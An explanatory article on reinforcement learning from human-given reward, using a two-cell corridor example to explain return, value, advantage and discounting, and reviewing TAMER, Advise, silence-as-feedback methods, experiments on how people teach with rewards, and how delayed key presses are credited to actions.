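# Return, value functions and discounting when a person supplies the reward

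## What are return, value and the discount factor?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as one point for winning a game or minus one for each step in a maze. In other methods the reward comes from a person, who may watch a robot and press one key to approve and another to disapprove, pick the better of two short recordings of behaviour, or judge a language model's answers. Human reward is a number that a person gives to evaluate an agent's behaviour.

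Methods that learn from people mostly use the mathematics developed for programmed rewards. Its central terms are return, value, advantage and discount factor, and their definitions rest on assumptions about what reward is. Those assumptions hold almost automatically when a programmer writes the reward rule, but they may not hold when a person supplies the reward.

### The model and a small example

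The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five components:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
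- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts.

At each time step, the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives the reward, and the environment moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

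A corridor with two cells and a goal illustrates return, value and the discount factor. From left to right, it contains cell A, cell B and the goal G. The agent has two actions. "Right" moves it from A to B and from B to G. "Left" moves it from B to A and leaves it in place if it is already in A. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the task; every other action gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

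### Return

The return is the sum of rewards from a given step on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent takes now, r₁ is the reward for the next action, and so on. An agent that starts in A and goes right twice receives 0 and then 10, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it first bumps against the left wall and then goes right twice, the 10 comes one step later and the return falls to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

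*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) points out that some authors give the reward for the action at step t the index t, while others use t + 1 because the agent sees the reward together with the next state. The choice makes no difference when all steps are equally long. Under both conventions the first reward has weight 1, so stepping from B into G is worth the full 10, not 9.

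### Value and advantage

A return belongs to one particular run. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the theory works with averages. The state-value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Averaging Q over the policy's own choices gives back V:

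Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a)

The advantage, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. (The corridor also has a cell A, but the advantage is written with a superscript and a pair in brackets.) In the chess comparison from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), V scores a position under a fixed way of playing, Q scores the position together with the move about to be made, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's usual play.

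All three depend on the policy. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at every step to choose between left and right. Its values are then about 7.91 in B and 6.47 in A, because it wastes many steps. Going right from B still brings 10 immediately, so the move has an advantage of about +2.09 under this policy. If the agent already goes right every time, the advantage of going right from B is zero. The advantage differs because it is measured relative to what the agent usually does, even though the move and its result are the same in both cases.

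To compute values nobody has to add up endless sums. The return from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking averages on both sides yields the Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

For a known environment and a fixed policy, each state gives one linear equation, and solving these equations together gives the values. The coin-tossing values above come from two such equations: V(B) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × V(A), and V(A) = ½ × 0.9 × V(B) + ½ × 0.9 × V(A).

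Usually the question is which policy is best. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, at least one deterministic policy has the highest value in every state at once. An asterisk marks its values, V* and Q*, and they satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the best action replaces the average over actions:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), with V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a)

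In the corridor, we can solve this by working backwards from the goal. Nothing follows G, so its value is 0. From B, going right gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, so Q*(B, right) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. No route from B can bring more than 10, so V*(B) = 10. From A, going right gives no reward and leads to B, so Q*(A, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A can only postpone the same reward, so V*(A) = 9. Going left from either cell leads to A and gives no reward, so Q*(A, left) and Q*(B, left) are both 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

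| Cell | Action | Next | Reward | Q* | V* of the cell | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A | left | A | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| B | right | G | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | left | A | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 |

The optimal advantage is zero for a best action and negative for every other action. It is more negative for going left in B than in A, because going left sets the agent back two steps in B and one in A. Three of the four moves have a reward of exactly 0, so only the value functions distinguish the correct move among them from the minor delay and the step back from the state next to the goal.

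Working backwards by hand is impractical for large problems, but a computer can do something similar with value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the optimal Bellman equation to all entries. If every Q in the corridor starts at 0, the first sweep sets Q(B, right) to 10 and leaves the rest at 0. The second sets Q(A, right) to 9. The third sets both entries for "left" to 8.1, and further sweeps change nothing. Each sweep carries the effect of the reward at G one step further back. Chen and colleagues prove that each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less. In the corridor, that error goes from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 0.

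### Three readings of γ

The most direct reading of γ is as a weight on later reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by one step counts for 90% of its size, and a reward delayed by ten steps counts for 35%. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic. In the corridor, a myopic agent still goes right from B, where the next move earns 10, but in A both actions have the value 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward, so going left from A is worth 10, the same as going right, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of "left" never reaches the reward.

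γ also sets an approximate horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which comes to 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The number comes from adding up the weights: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). An agent that receives 1 on every step forever, with γ = 0.9, has a return of 10, the same as an agent that counts ten steps in full and ignores everything after them. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, call the horizon a rule of thumb, and it deserves no more than that. There is no cut-off at step ten. About 35% of the total weight lies beyond it, and a reward of 100 that is twenty steps away still counts for about 12, more than a reward of 10 now. The horizon is a fair guide when rewards are of similar size and a poor one when a single distant reward is very large.

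The remaining interpretation of γ is mathematical. In a task without an end, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, and two policies with infinite returns cannot be ranked by their returns. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite; if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shrinking error of value iteration depends on the same condition. The same text also lists problems with an alternative objective, the long-run average reward per step, which needs no γ.

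The literature also uses the term "discount rate", which can be confusing. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain that a higher γ means a lower discount rate, but elsewhere in the same article they describe small values of γ as low discount rates. The term "discount factor", meaning γ itself, avoids this confusion.

### A discount factor is per step

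How quickly a given γ discounts reward in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. Knox and Stone mention an earlier system that learned from a human trainer, by Pilarski and colleagues from 2011, with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds. A second holds 200 such steps, and 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight. The horizon of 100 steps was half a second long. In Knox and Stone's own experiments in a grid of cells, a step took about 800 milliseconds, so the same γ would give a horizon of 80 seconds, and a reward one second away would keep almost 99% of its weight.

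This difference is large for someone pressing keys. A person takes roughly half a second to see a move and react to it, whereas over 80 seconds the agent may make a hundred moves and the trainer may respond to many of them. Comparing the γ of two studies is therefore nearly meaningless without also comparing their step lengths.

If γ is the discount per second and a step lasts Δ seconds, the discount per step is γ^Δ. In De Asis and Sutton's example, a robot takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, so a discount of 0.5 per second becomes 0.5^0.03, or about 0.98, per step. If an engineer shortens the steps without changing the per-step discount, the agent becomes more short-sighted in real time. Tallec and colleagues show that its horizon in seconds shrinks towards zero as the steps do. They set the per-step discount to γ^Δ and also multiply the rewards by the step length, so that more frequent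 steps do not increase the total reward.

Even with the right γ, short steps make it harder to rank actions. An action that lasts 5 milliseconds can hardly change what happens afterwards, so Q(s, a) is nearly the same for all actions and nearly equal to V(s). Tallec and colleagues prove that the gap between Q and V shrinks in proportion to the step length. Learning algorithms only estimate Q, and once the errors in the estimate are larger than this gap, the ranking of actions becomes unreliable. In their experiments, standard methods that learn Q with neural networks broke down at small time steps. They instead learn the value and the advantage separately, dividing the advantage by the step length so that it does not vanish.

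When every step lasts equally long, discounting the first reward as well would multiply all returns by the same factor and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. De Asis and Sutton show that this no longer holds when the intervals vary, as they do on real robots. They propose discounting each reward, including the first, by the time that has passed. In a simulated robot-arm task with irregular intervals, an agent trained on this return never did worse than one trained on the usual return once both were properly tuned, and sometimes did clearly better.

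### Episodic and continuing tasks

The corridor is an episodic task, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. A new episode may then start afresh, but its rewards don't count toward the return of the old one. If every episode is certain to end, γ = 1 can be used, because the return is a sum of finitely many terms. The corridor does not meet that condition, because an agent can stay in A indefinitely.

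A continuing task has no end. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to a start state and the same stream of reward continues. Knox and Stone observe that a designer can make an episodic task continuing without changing the environment, by having the agent treat its arrival at the goal as a move to the start. Suppose the corridor works this way, so that going right from B gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent back in A. The best policy is still to go right everywhere, but the values are much higher because the agent can now collect the 10 repeatedly. A full round takes two steps, so V*(B) = 10 + 0.81 × V*(B). This gives V*(B) ≈ 52.6 and V*(A) = 0.9 × V*(B) ≈ 47.4.

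With the programmed reward, the same behaviour is optimal in both versions of the corridor. The versions differ in whether entering G ends the agent's chance to collect reward. In the episodic version it does, so the agent gives up any reward it could have collected by staying in the corridor. Here that amount is zero, because no other move is rewarded. In the continuing version, the agent keeps acting after it enters G, so it would give up nothing even if other moves were rewarded.

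### What the trainer wants and what the agent maximises

An agent can maximise its expected return without behaving as someone wanted. Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective from the learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants the agent to do, which the trainer knows and the agent does not. The learning objective is the quantity that the agent's algorithm maximises, and the algorithm's designer chooses it. In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her and rewards every movement that fits this aim. A possible learning objective is the expected sum of all her future rewards.

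An agent can therefore maximise its learning objective and still fail at the task. Suppose the task objective in the corridor is to reach G as fast as possible. With a reward of 10 for entering G and γ = 0.9, the agent maximises its learning objective by going right twice, which is also the fastest route. With γ = 0, an agent that stays in A forever also maximises its learning objective, because no action in A brings immediate reward. More training or a better algorithm will not fix this, because the problem is the value of γ, which the designer chose and the trainer may never have heard of.

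A programmer who writes the reward usually corrects the agent's behavior by adjusting the reward and γ together. When people give the reward, the designer still controls γ and whether the agent treats the task as episodic or continuing, but not the reward itself. Knox and Stone argue that designers should fit the discounting to the reward people actually give, rather than count on trainers to adapt their reward. They acknowledge that trainers are somewhat flexible, since people can follow instructions and seem to adapt to the algorithm they are training.

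### Four assumptions about reward

One unstated assumption in the corridor calculations above is that the reward function is fixed. Chen and colleagues state that neither the reward function nor the transition probabilities change over time, which allows a single table of optimal values to exist. If entering G gave a reward of 10 today and 5 next week, V*(B) = 10 would no longer hold next week. A trainer's rewards may well shift in this way. Knox and Stone expect people's standards to move during a session, so they advise giving more weight to a trainer's recent signals.

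Reward also depends only on the state and the action. Going right from A gives the same reward whether the agent has just started or has just retreated from B, and whether it always goes right or is doing so for the first time in an hour. A person who has watched the whole session might reward those moves differently.

The Bellman equation also treats the reward for an action as arriving on the step when the agent takes it, so r(s, a) is credited to the state and action that earned it. People take time to see what happened, judge it and press a key. If the agent has moved on by then, the reward is credited to the wrong state and action.

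Finally, the rewards are meant to be summed. Discounting aside, two rewards of 5 are worth exactly as much as one of 10, and an agent that can collect small rewards forever is right to do so. A trainer who presses the approval key as the agent moves from A to B may have meant only that the move was correct, but an algorithm that maximises return will still add that reward to the others.

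## What does a person's "good" or "bad" stand for?

When a trainer presses the approval key as the agent moves from A to B, the agent receives a positive number and no explanation. The number could stand for at least four quantities:

- the immediate reward for the move, r(s, a);
- the long-run value of the move, Q*(s, a);
- whether the move was correct, with 1 for yes and 0 for no;
- the advantage of the move over the agent's current behaviour, Aπ(s, a).

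The four moves in the corridor get quite different numbers under these readings, and the agent should respond differently under each one. The advantages in the table are for an agent that already behaves optimally.

| Reading | A, right | A, left | B, right | B, left | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Add up the numbers, using the task's γ |
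| Action value | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | Take the move with the highest number (γ = 0) |
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Imitate the moves marked 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 | Shift the policy towards moves with higher numbers |

Immediate rewards are what the standard theory expects, and they leave the looking ahead to the agent.

When the trainer gives action values, they have already taken future consequences into account. The agent only has to compare the values of the moves available now, which is equivalent to maximising reward with γ = 0. The size of a correctness label has no meaning. A 1 means "this was the right move" in both A and B, although B is closer to the goal.

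Advantages indicate the direction in which the agent should change. An optimal agent never receives a positive advantage. For the agent that tosses a coin at every step, the four advantages are about +0.65, −0.65, +2.09 and −2.09, so the same trainer would praise both moves to the right.

In each cell, "right" has the highest number under the action-value, advantage and correctness readings, so an agent that takes the highest number behaves well under any of the three. If the numbers are immediate rewards, that agent gets stuck in A. Adding the numbers up is safe for immediate rewards but can go badly wrong under the other readings.

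### Why adding up action values counts the future twice

The value of going right from A is 9, which is the 10 at the goal discounted by one step. Suppose the trainer gives this 9, then gives 10 for the move from B into G, and the agent treats both as ordinary rewards. Its return from A is then 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, although the true return is 9, because the sum counts the reward at G twice, once in the trainer's 9 and again in the trainer's 10.

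In a longer corridor the error grows. A reward that lies n steps ahead is part of the action value of every move on the way to it, including the move that finally earns it, so the sum contains it n + 1 times. Along an optimal path without chance events, where Q₀, Q₁ and so on are the action values of successive moves:

Q₀ + γQ₁ + γ²Q₂ + … = r₀ + 2γr₁ + 3γ²r₂ + …

Adding up action values can also keep an agent away from its goal, because the agent can collect more by delaying. An agent in B that goes left and then right twice collects 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, whereas entering G at once gives it 10.

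### TAMER: predict the trainer and take the best prediction

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is the best-known system built on the action-value reading. Knox and Stone introduced it in 2008 and developed it into a general framework in 2009. Its premise is that a person who judges a move has already considered where the move leads. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, describe its two parts: the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback, and in each state it takes the action with the highest prediction. If Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward, the rule is

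chosen action = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

There is no term for future reward in this rule. All the foresight has to come from the trainer.

In the 2008 version, a list of numerical features describes each state, and the prediction for an action is a weighted sum of the changes in those features. After each signal, the program compares the trainer's number with its prediction and shifts the weights in proportion to the error. To choose an action, it works out which state each action would lead to, so it needs a model of the actions' effects beforehand.

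In one version of the corridor, the only feature is position, which equals 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in G. Its weight starts at 0. The agent goes right from A, and the trainer presses a key once to give +1. The error is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the weight rises to 0.5. TAMER now predicts +0.5 for going right from B, since that also raises the position by 1, and −0.5 for going left. The agent has therefore learned to go right from B, although the trainer has never judged it there.

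The decision rule doesn't need exact action values. Shah and colleagues point out that it also works with correctness labels, provided the agent tries enough actions to find the right ones. It fails with immediate rewards, as it would in cell A. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages. The advantage result is not settled, because Shah and colleagues cite other experiments in which TAMER learned well from advantages.

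They ran the same tests with Q-learning, a standard method that treats each signal as an immediate reward and estimates the long-run sum. It did well with all three kinds of feedback. For correctness labels, they argue that an agent that always matches the trainer's intended policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes a term. This argument holds only if every policy collects labels for equally long, which is not true in the corridor, where the labels stop when the agent enters G.

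### Treating feedback as evidence about the right policy

TAMER still turns approval into a quantity. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of methods that learn from human feedback, contrasts this with a categorical interpretation, in which feedback marks behaviour as good or bad but not by how much. Predicting feedback then becomes a classification problem instead of a regression problem. A designer who converts "good" into points must decide how many points it is worth, and Poole and Lee note that the right number varies between problems and is hard to choose.

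In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed to leave out the conversion. Their algorithm, Advise, takes "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions and calculates how likely each action is to be the best one. It assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that the signal sometimes comes out wrong. A number C, the consistency, is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If Δ is the number of "right" labels that an action has received in a state minus the number of "wrong" labels, then

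P(action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a single "right" for going right from A gives a probability of 0.8 that going right is the best action, and a second raises it to about 0.94. A later "wrong" brings it back to 0.8. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than chance, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many arrive. If only one action per state can be best, labels on the other actions also affect the probability. With two actions, a "wrong" for going left raises the probability that going right is best by as much as a "right" for going right does.

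Advise works alongside an ordinary learner that receives a programmed reward, and it multiplies the learner's action probabilities by those inferred from the trainer's labels. If the agent's own experience in A favours "right" by 0.6 to 0.4 and the labels favour it by 0.8 to 0.2, the products are 0.48 and 0.08, which makes "right" about 86% likely. The labels are not added to the rewards, so they cannot inflate the return.

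Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5 by 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 by 4 grid. They scored each method relative to the same learner without feedback, which counts as 0. When every action received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting labels into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. They also tried labelling only one action in ten, and labelling every action with only 55% of the labels correct. In one of these two conditions (the paper's table and text differ on which), Advise fell to about 0 in both games, while extra reward fell to −0.47 in Pac-Man, which is worse than learning without feedback. With labels on half the actions and 80% of them correct, however, a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action did better than Advise in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 against 0.13.

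These results have two limitations. Advise was given the true value of C, while the competing methods used settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. The trainer was a program that looked up the best action in a table a person had filled in beforehand, so it was built to give correctness labels. The experiments therefore show how much an agent can gain from such labels, but not whether people give them.

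### What silence means

People do not comment on every move, and each reading of their feedback treats the moves without comments differently. For an agent that adds up rewards, silence is a reward of 0, which is better than a scolding and worse than praise. The 2008 version of TAMER does not change its weights when the signal is 0. Advise also learns nothing from silence, because Δ changes only when a label arrives and the method makes no assumption about how often the trainer will comment.

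Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observed that some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal, and they treated silence as informative. They presented two algorithms that interpret feedback as discrete communication whose meaning depends on both the behaviour the trainer wants and the trainer's strategy. Their approach, which became known as Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), lets the probability of silence differ after correct and incorrect actions, and uses Bayes' rule to update the agent's beliefs after a silence.

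Imagine a trainer who mainly scolds. She stays silent after 80% of correct moves and after only 20% of incorrect ones. The agent goes right from A, with no idea yet whether this is correct, and hears nothing. The probability that the move was correct rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This silence is evidence as strong as a "right" from a trainer with a consistency of 0.8. If a trainer mainly praises, and stays silent after 20% of correct moves and 80% of incorrect ones, silence instead lowers the probability that the move was correct to 0.2. Silence carries no information only when the two rates are equal.

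The agent therefore needs some idea of the trainer's strategy, which it can infer from the feedback itself. Once explicit praise and scolding have made the right action clear in some states, the agent can use the trainer's silences in those states to learn whether she tends to stay silent after correct actions or after mistakes.

### How people use reward and punishment

A group of psychologists and computer scientists designed a task to test whether people mean their signals as rewards. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported the same two experiments along with several new ones, so the two papers are not independent confirmations of each other.

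The task uses a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up twice and then right twice to a house in the top right corner. It must stay out of the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. Participants respond to each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (+1).

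The researchers looked for positive circuits, which they call positive reward cycles. These are loops that bring the dog back to where it started with a total reward above zero. A dog that maximises reward would walk such a loop forever, so a teacher who thinks of feedback as reward should avoid creating one, for instance by rewarding only arrival at the house. If the teacher instead means "that step was correct", a positive circuit is harmless, because the learner is not supposed to try to accumulate praise.

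In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog. The six steps of one possible loop, along most of the path and back through the garden, earned +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Of the participants, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they were not assuming that dogs ignore later rewards. Another 80 people did the same task, half with a scale of physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, and half with a scale of spoken praise and scolding. Positive loops appeared for 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the spoken one.

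Only some of these people were labelling correct actions. When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of responses, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Their feedback seems to have depended on the type of tile the dog stood on, which is not one of the four quantities in the table. The researchers suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to recognise types of tile.

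In the next experiments, participants believed they were training one dog over several days, but its behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first, 37 people watched the dog improve, perform perfectly for two days and then walk the loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average and was positive for 24 of the 37. In a longer version, 41 people watched seven perfect days before the loop. The loop's average was then +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had shrunk but not disappeared.

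The case for communication is weakest in the longer version, because a teacher who withdraws rewards as the dog learns is doing roughly what someone managing incentives would do. Ho and colleagues reply that they checked only one loop and that the totals for others may have stayed positive. They add that a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative.

In the last three experiments, with 180 participants each, the learners responded to the feedback. Some maximised the sum of rewards, and others inferred from each signal which policy the teacher wanted. Two experiments used dogs and the third a virtual four-year-old boy. Participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path but were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the learners that inferred a policy. Reward maximisers tended to go back and forth collecting praise, and participants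 did not respond by lowering their rewards for steps along the path.

In simulations, all the types of learner learned the task from a fixed scheme that rewarded arrival at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, so the task itself was not the problem. People did not find this scheme in their ten short training days. It is unclear whether they would have found it with more time, given how far praise fell in the longer experiment with the preprogrammed dog.

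These results are strong evidence against the immediate-reward reading but help less in deciding among the others. In the corridor, the loop from A to B and back totals 0 if the numbers are immediate rewards, 17.1 if action values, 1 if correctness labels and −1.9 if optimal advantages. A positive total is thus compatible with both action values and correctness labels, and some details of the data support each. Participants used punishment about as much as reward, which fits correctness labels better, since action values are never negative in a task like the corridor. But people who trained the dog for eight days gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house, which is expected of action values but not of plain labels. The longer experiment showed no reliable difference of this kind.

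The evidence also comes from online participants teaching on-screen learners on a single small map. None of the experiments presented the learner as a robot or an AI system, and they tested how people teach, not how real dogs or children understand the teaching. Participants had to respond to every step, so the experiments provide little evidence about silence that a trainer chooses freely. Ho and colleagues expect people to mix strategies in many settings. They also doubt that using feedback to communicate is wholly separate from using it to reward, because praise can mean "correct" partly because it is pleasant, and few people would think of using shocks to mean "well done".

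In a 2020 follow-up, *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues varied how much the offender lost. They found that people expect a punishment that causes no loss, but clearly communicates disapproval, to work as well as one that causes a loss. If people thought punishment worked through the numerical loss, they should have expected the punishment without one to be useless.

Even a communicative signal can be about more than the action. Ho and colleagues describe older studies, by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, in which people's response to praise depended on whether they thought the teacher knew their ability. If they thought the teacher did not know it, they took praise as good news about themselves. If they thought the teacher did, they took praise badly and criticism well. A learner that converts every "good" into the same positive number cannot represent this difference.

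## Which action does a late signal belong to?

Suppose the agent in the corridor goes right from A and then turns back left from B. The trainer approves of the first move, but by the time she presses the key, the agent is already making the second. An algorithm that assigns each signal to the current action will credit the move left from B instead. This error occurs whether the key press stands for a reward, an action value or a correctness label.

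When a trainer presses a key at time t, she is always judging something that happened before t. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, who used TAMER to train a robot, assume that the only sources of delay are evaluating the move and pressing the key. TAMER's premise is that the trainer judges with foresight, so she does not wait to see long-term effects. This makes credit assignment, the task of deciding which earlier states and actions a signal refers to, much easier than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward at the end of a game may depend on any earlier move, but a key press should refer to something that happened within about the last second.

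### How late are people?

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the feedback delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in its work with a robot, citing Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, for this range. Knox and Stone's grid-world experiments follow the dissertation's version of TAMER but assume a delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds.

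The lower limit comes from research on reaction times. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, and supported this with a 1984 study in which William Hockley measured how quickly people answered in visual and memory search tasks. As the number of items grew, even the fastest answers became slower in the visual task, while in the memory task the fastest answers hardly changed but slow ones became more common.

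These results suggest that the delay depends on how hard the judgement is, so a single range is unlikely to fit every task. They also come from people who had to answer a clear question, whereas a trainer decides for herself whether a move deserves a response. The grid-world range starts below the 0.2 seconds that Knox and Stone had earlier treated as the minimum, possibly because the agent moved at regular intervals and trainers could anticipate the next move. The ranges are better understood as settings for particular tasks than as measurements of a delay common to all people and tasks.

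Whether the delay matters depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone report from experience that a trainer can label each move when moves are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They had not studied where the threshold lies. In their Tetris experiments, the agent made less than one move per second, and the program credited each signal to the latest move. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a step lasted about 150 milliseconds. This was too short for a trainer to label single actions, so the program had to divide the credit among several actions.

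### How TAMER divides a signal

The designer first chooses a delay density f, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the delay falls within it. When a signal arrives, the program goes through the recent steps as follows:

1. It looks up how many seconds ago each step began and ended.
2. For each step, it calculates the area under f between those two times.
3. It credits the step with that share of the signal.

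If step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, then

share of step i = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The shares sum to 1, and each is the probability that the trainer meant that step, assuming every signal has a single target. Knox and Stone expect this assumption to fail sometimes, but they think the harm is small because the method spreads credit over neighbouring steps anyway.

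With steps of 100 milliseconds and a delay that is equally likely to take any value from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the density is 1/0.6 across that range. If the press comes exactly at the end of a step, the two latest steps are too recent to receive any credit, and the six before them each receive 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. If the press comes 50 milliseconds into a step, the range touches seven steps. The middle five receive one sixth each, and the two at the ends receive one twelfth each.

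With longer steps, fewer key presses are split between actions. In the grid world, a step lasts 0.8 seconds and the delay is between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds. Suppose the trainer presses the key 0.3 seconds into a step. The part of the delay range from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds falls within the current step, so the current move gets 0.15/0.25, or 60%, of the credit, and the previous move gets the other 40%. A press less than 0.15 seconds into the step would go entirely to the previous move, and one more than 0.4 seconds into it entirely to the current move. If presses fell evenly over the step, the program would split only about 31% of them.

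The 60–40 split depends on treating a step as an interval. Knox and Stone do so because the result of an action stays on the screen until the next one, so the trainer may be judging it at any point in between. If the trainer reacted only to the moment when a move appears, the signal would be meant for the current move, which began 0.30 seconds before it. The previous move began 1.1 seconds before the signal, well outside the range, and should receive none of it.

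Slides on TAMER from the University of Texas at Austin draw the density forward from an event, to show when feedback may come, and backward from the feedback, to show when the event may have happened. Using the same curve both ways is justified only if the trainer is equally likely to comment on every move. If she mostly comments on mistakes, a press of the disapproval key probably refers to whichever recent move was a mistake, but a density over time alone cannot account for this.

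### What a wrong share does to learning

The 2009 algorithm updates its weights once per signal. It corrects them as the 2008 version does, but uses a blend of the recent steps' features, in which each step counts in proportion to its share. In the simple version of the corridor used earlier, a move's only feature is the change in position, that feature's weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

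The agent goes right from A, which changes the position by +1, and then left from B, which changes it by −1. The trainer gives +1 for the first move, but the press comes 0.30 seconds into the second. The first move gets 40% of the credit and the second gets 60%, so the blended feature is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and the weight changes by 0.5 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.1. The agent now predicts −0.1 for going right from A, although the trainer has just approved of that move. If the program had credited only the first move, the weight would have risen to 0.5.

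If the agent had gone right from B instead, both moves would have changed the position by +1. The blend would have been +1 and the weight would have risen to 0.5 however the credit was divided. Misplaced credit therefore does little harm while the agent keeps doing the same thing, and does the most harm when the agent changes direction around the time of the press.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a uniform delay density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The agents that nineteen people trained did better on average over the first five episodes than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned from programmed reward. The better version later caught up. The experiment shows that people can train an agent that acts faster than they can respond, but it did not compare different delay densities, so it provides no evidence for this range.

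### Aggregate and individual labels

The version of TAMER in the Knox and Stone grid world gives each step its own label. The label starts at 0, and each signal adds its value multiplied by the step's share. Once a step is too old to receive more credit, the program uses it as a training example. In the corridor case, a press of +1 gives "right from A" a label of 0.4 and "left from B" a label of 0.6. These are aggregate labels because each is the sum of all the credit the step has received.

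With individual labels, each press creates a separate training example for every step it may refer to. The label is the full value of the press, and the example's weight is the step's share. Both moves in the corridor would then get the label 1, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

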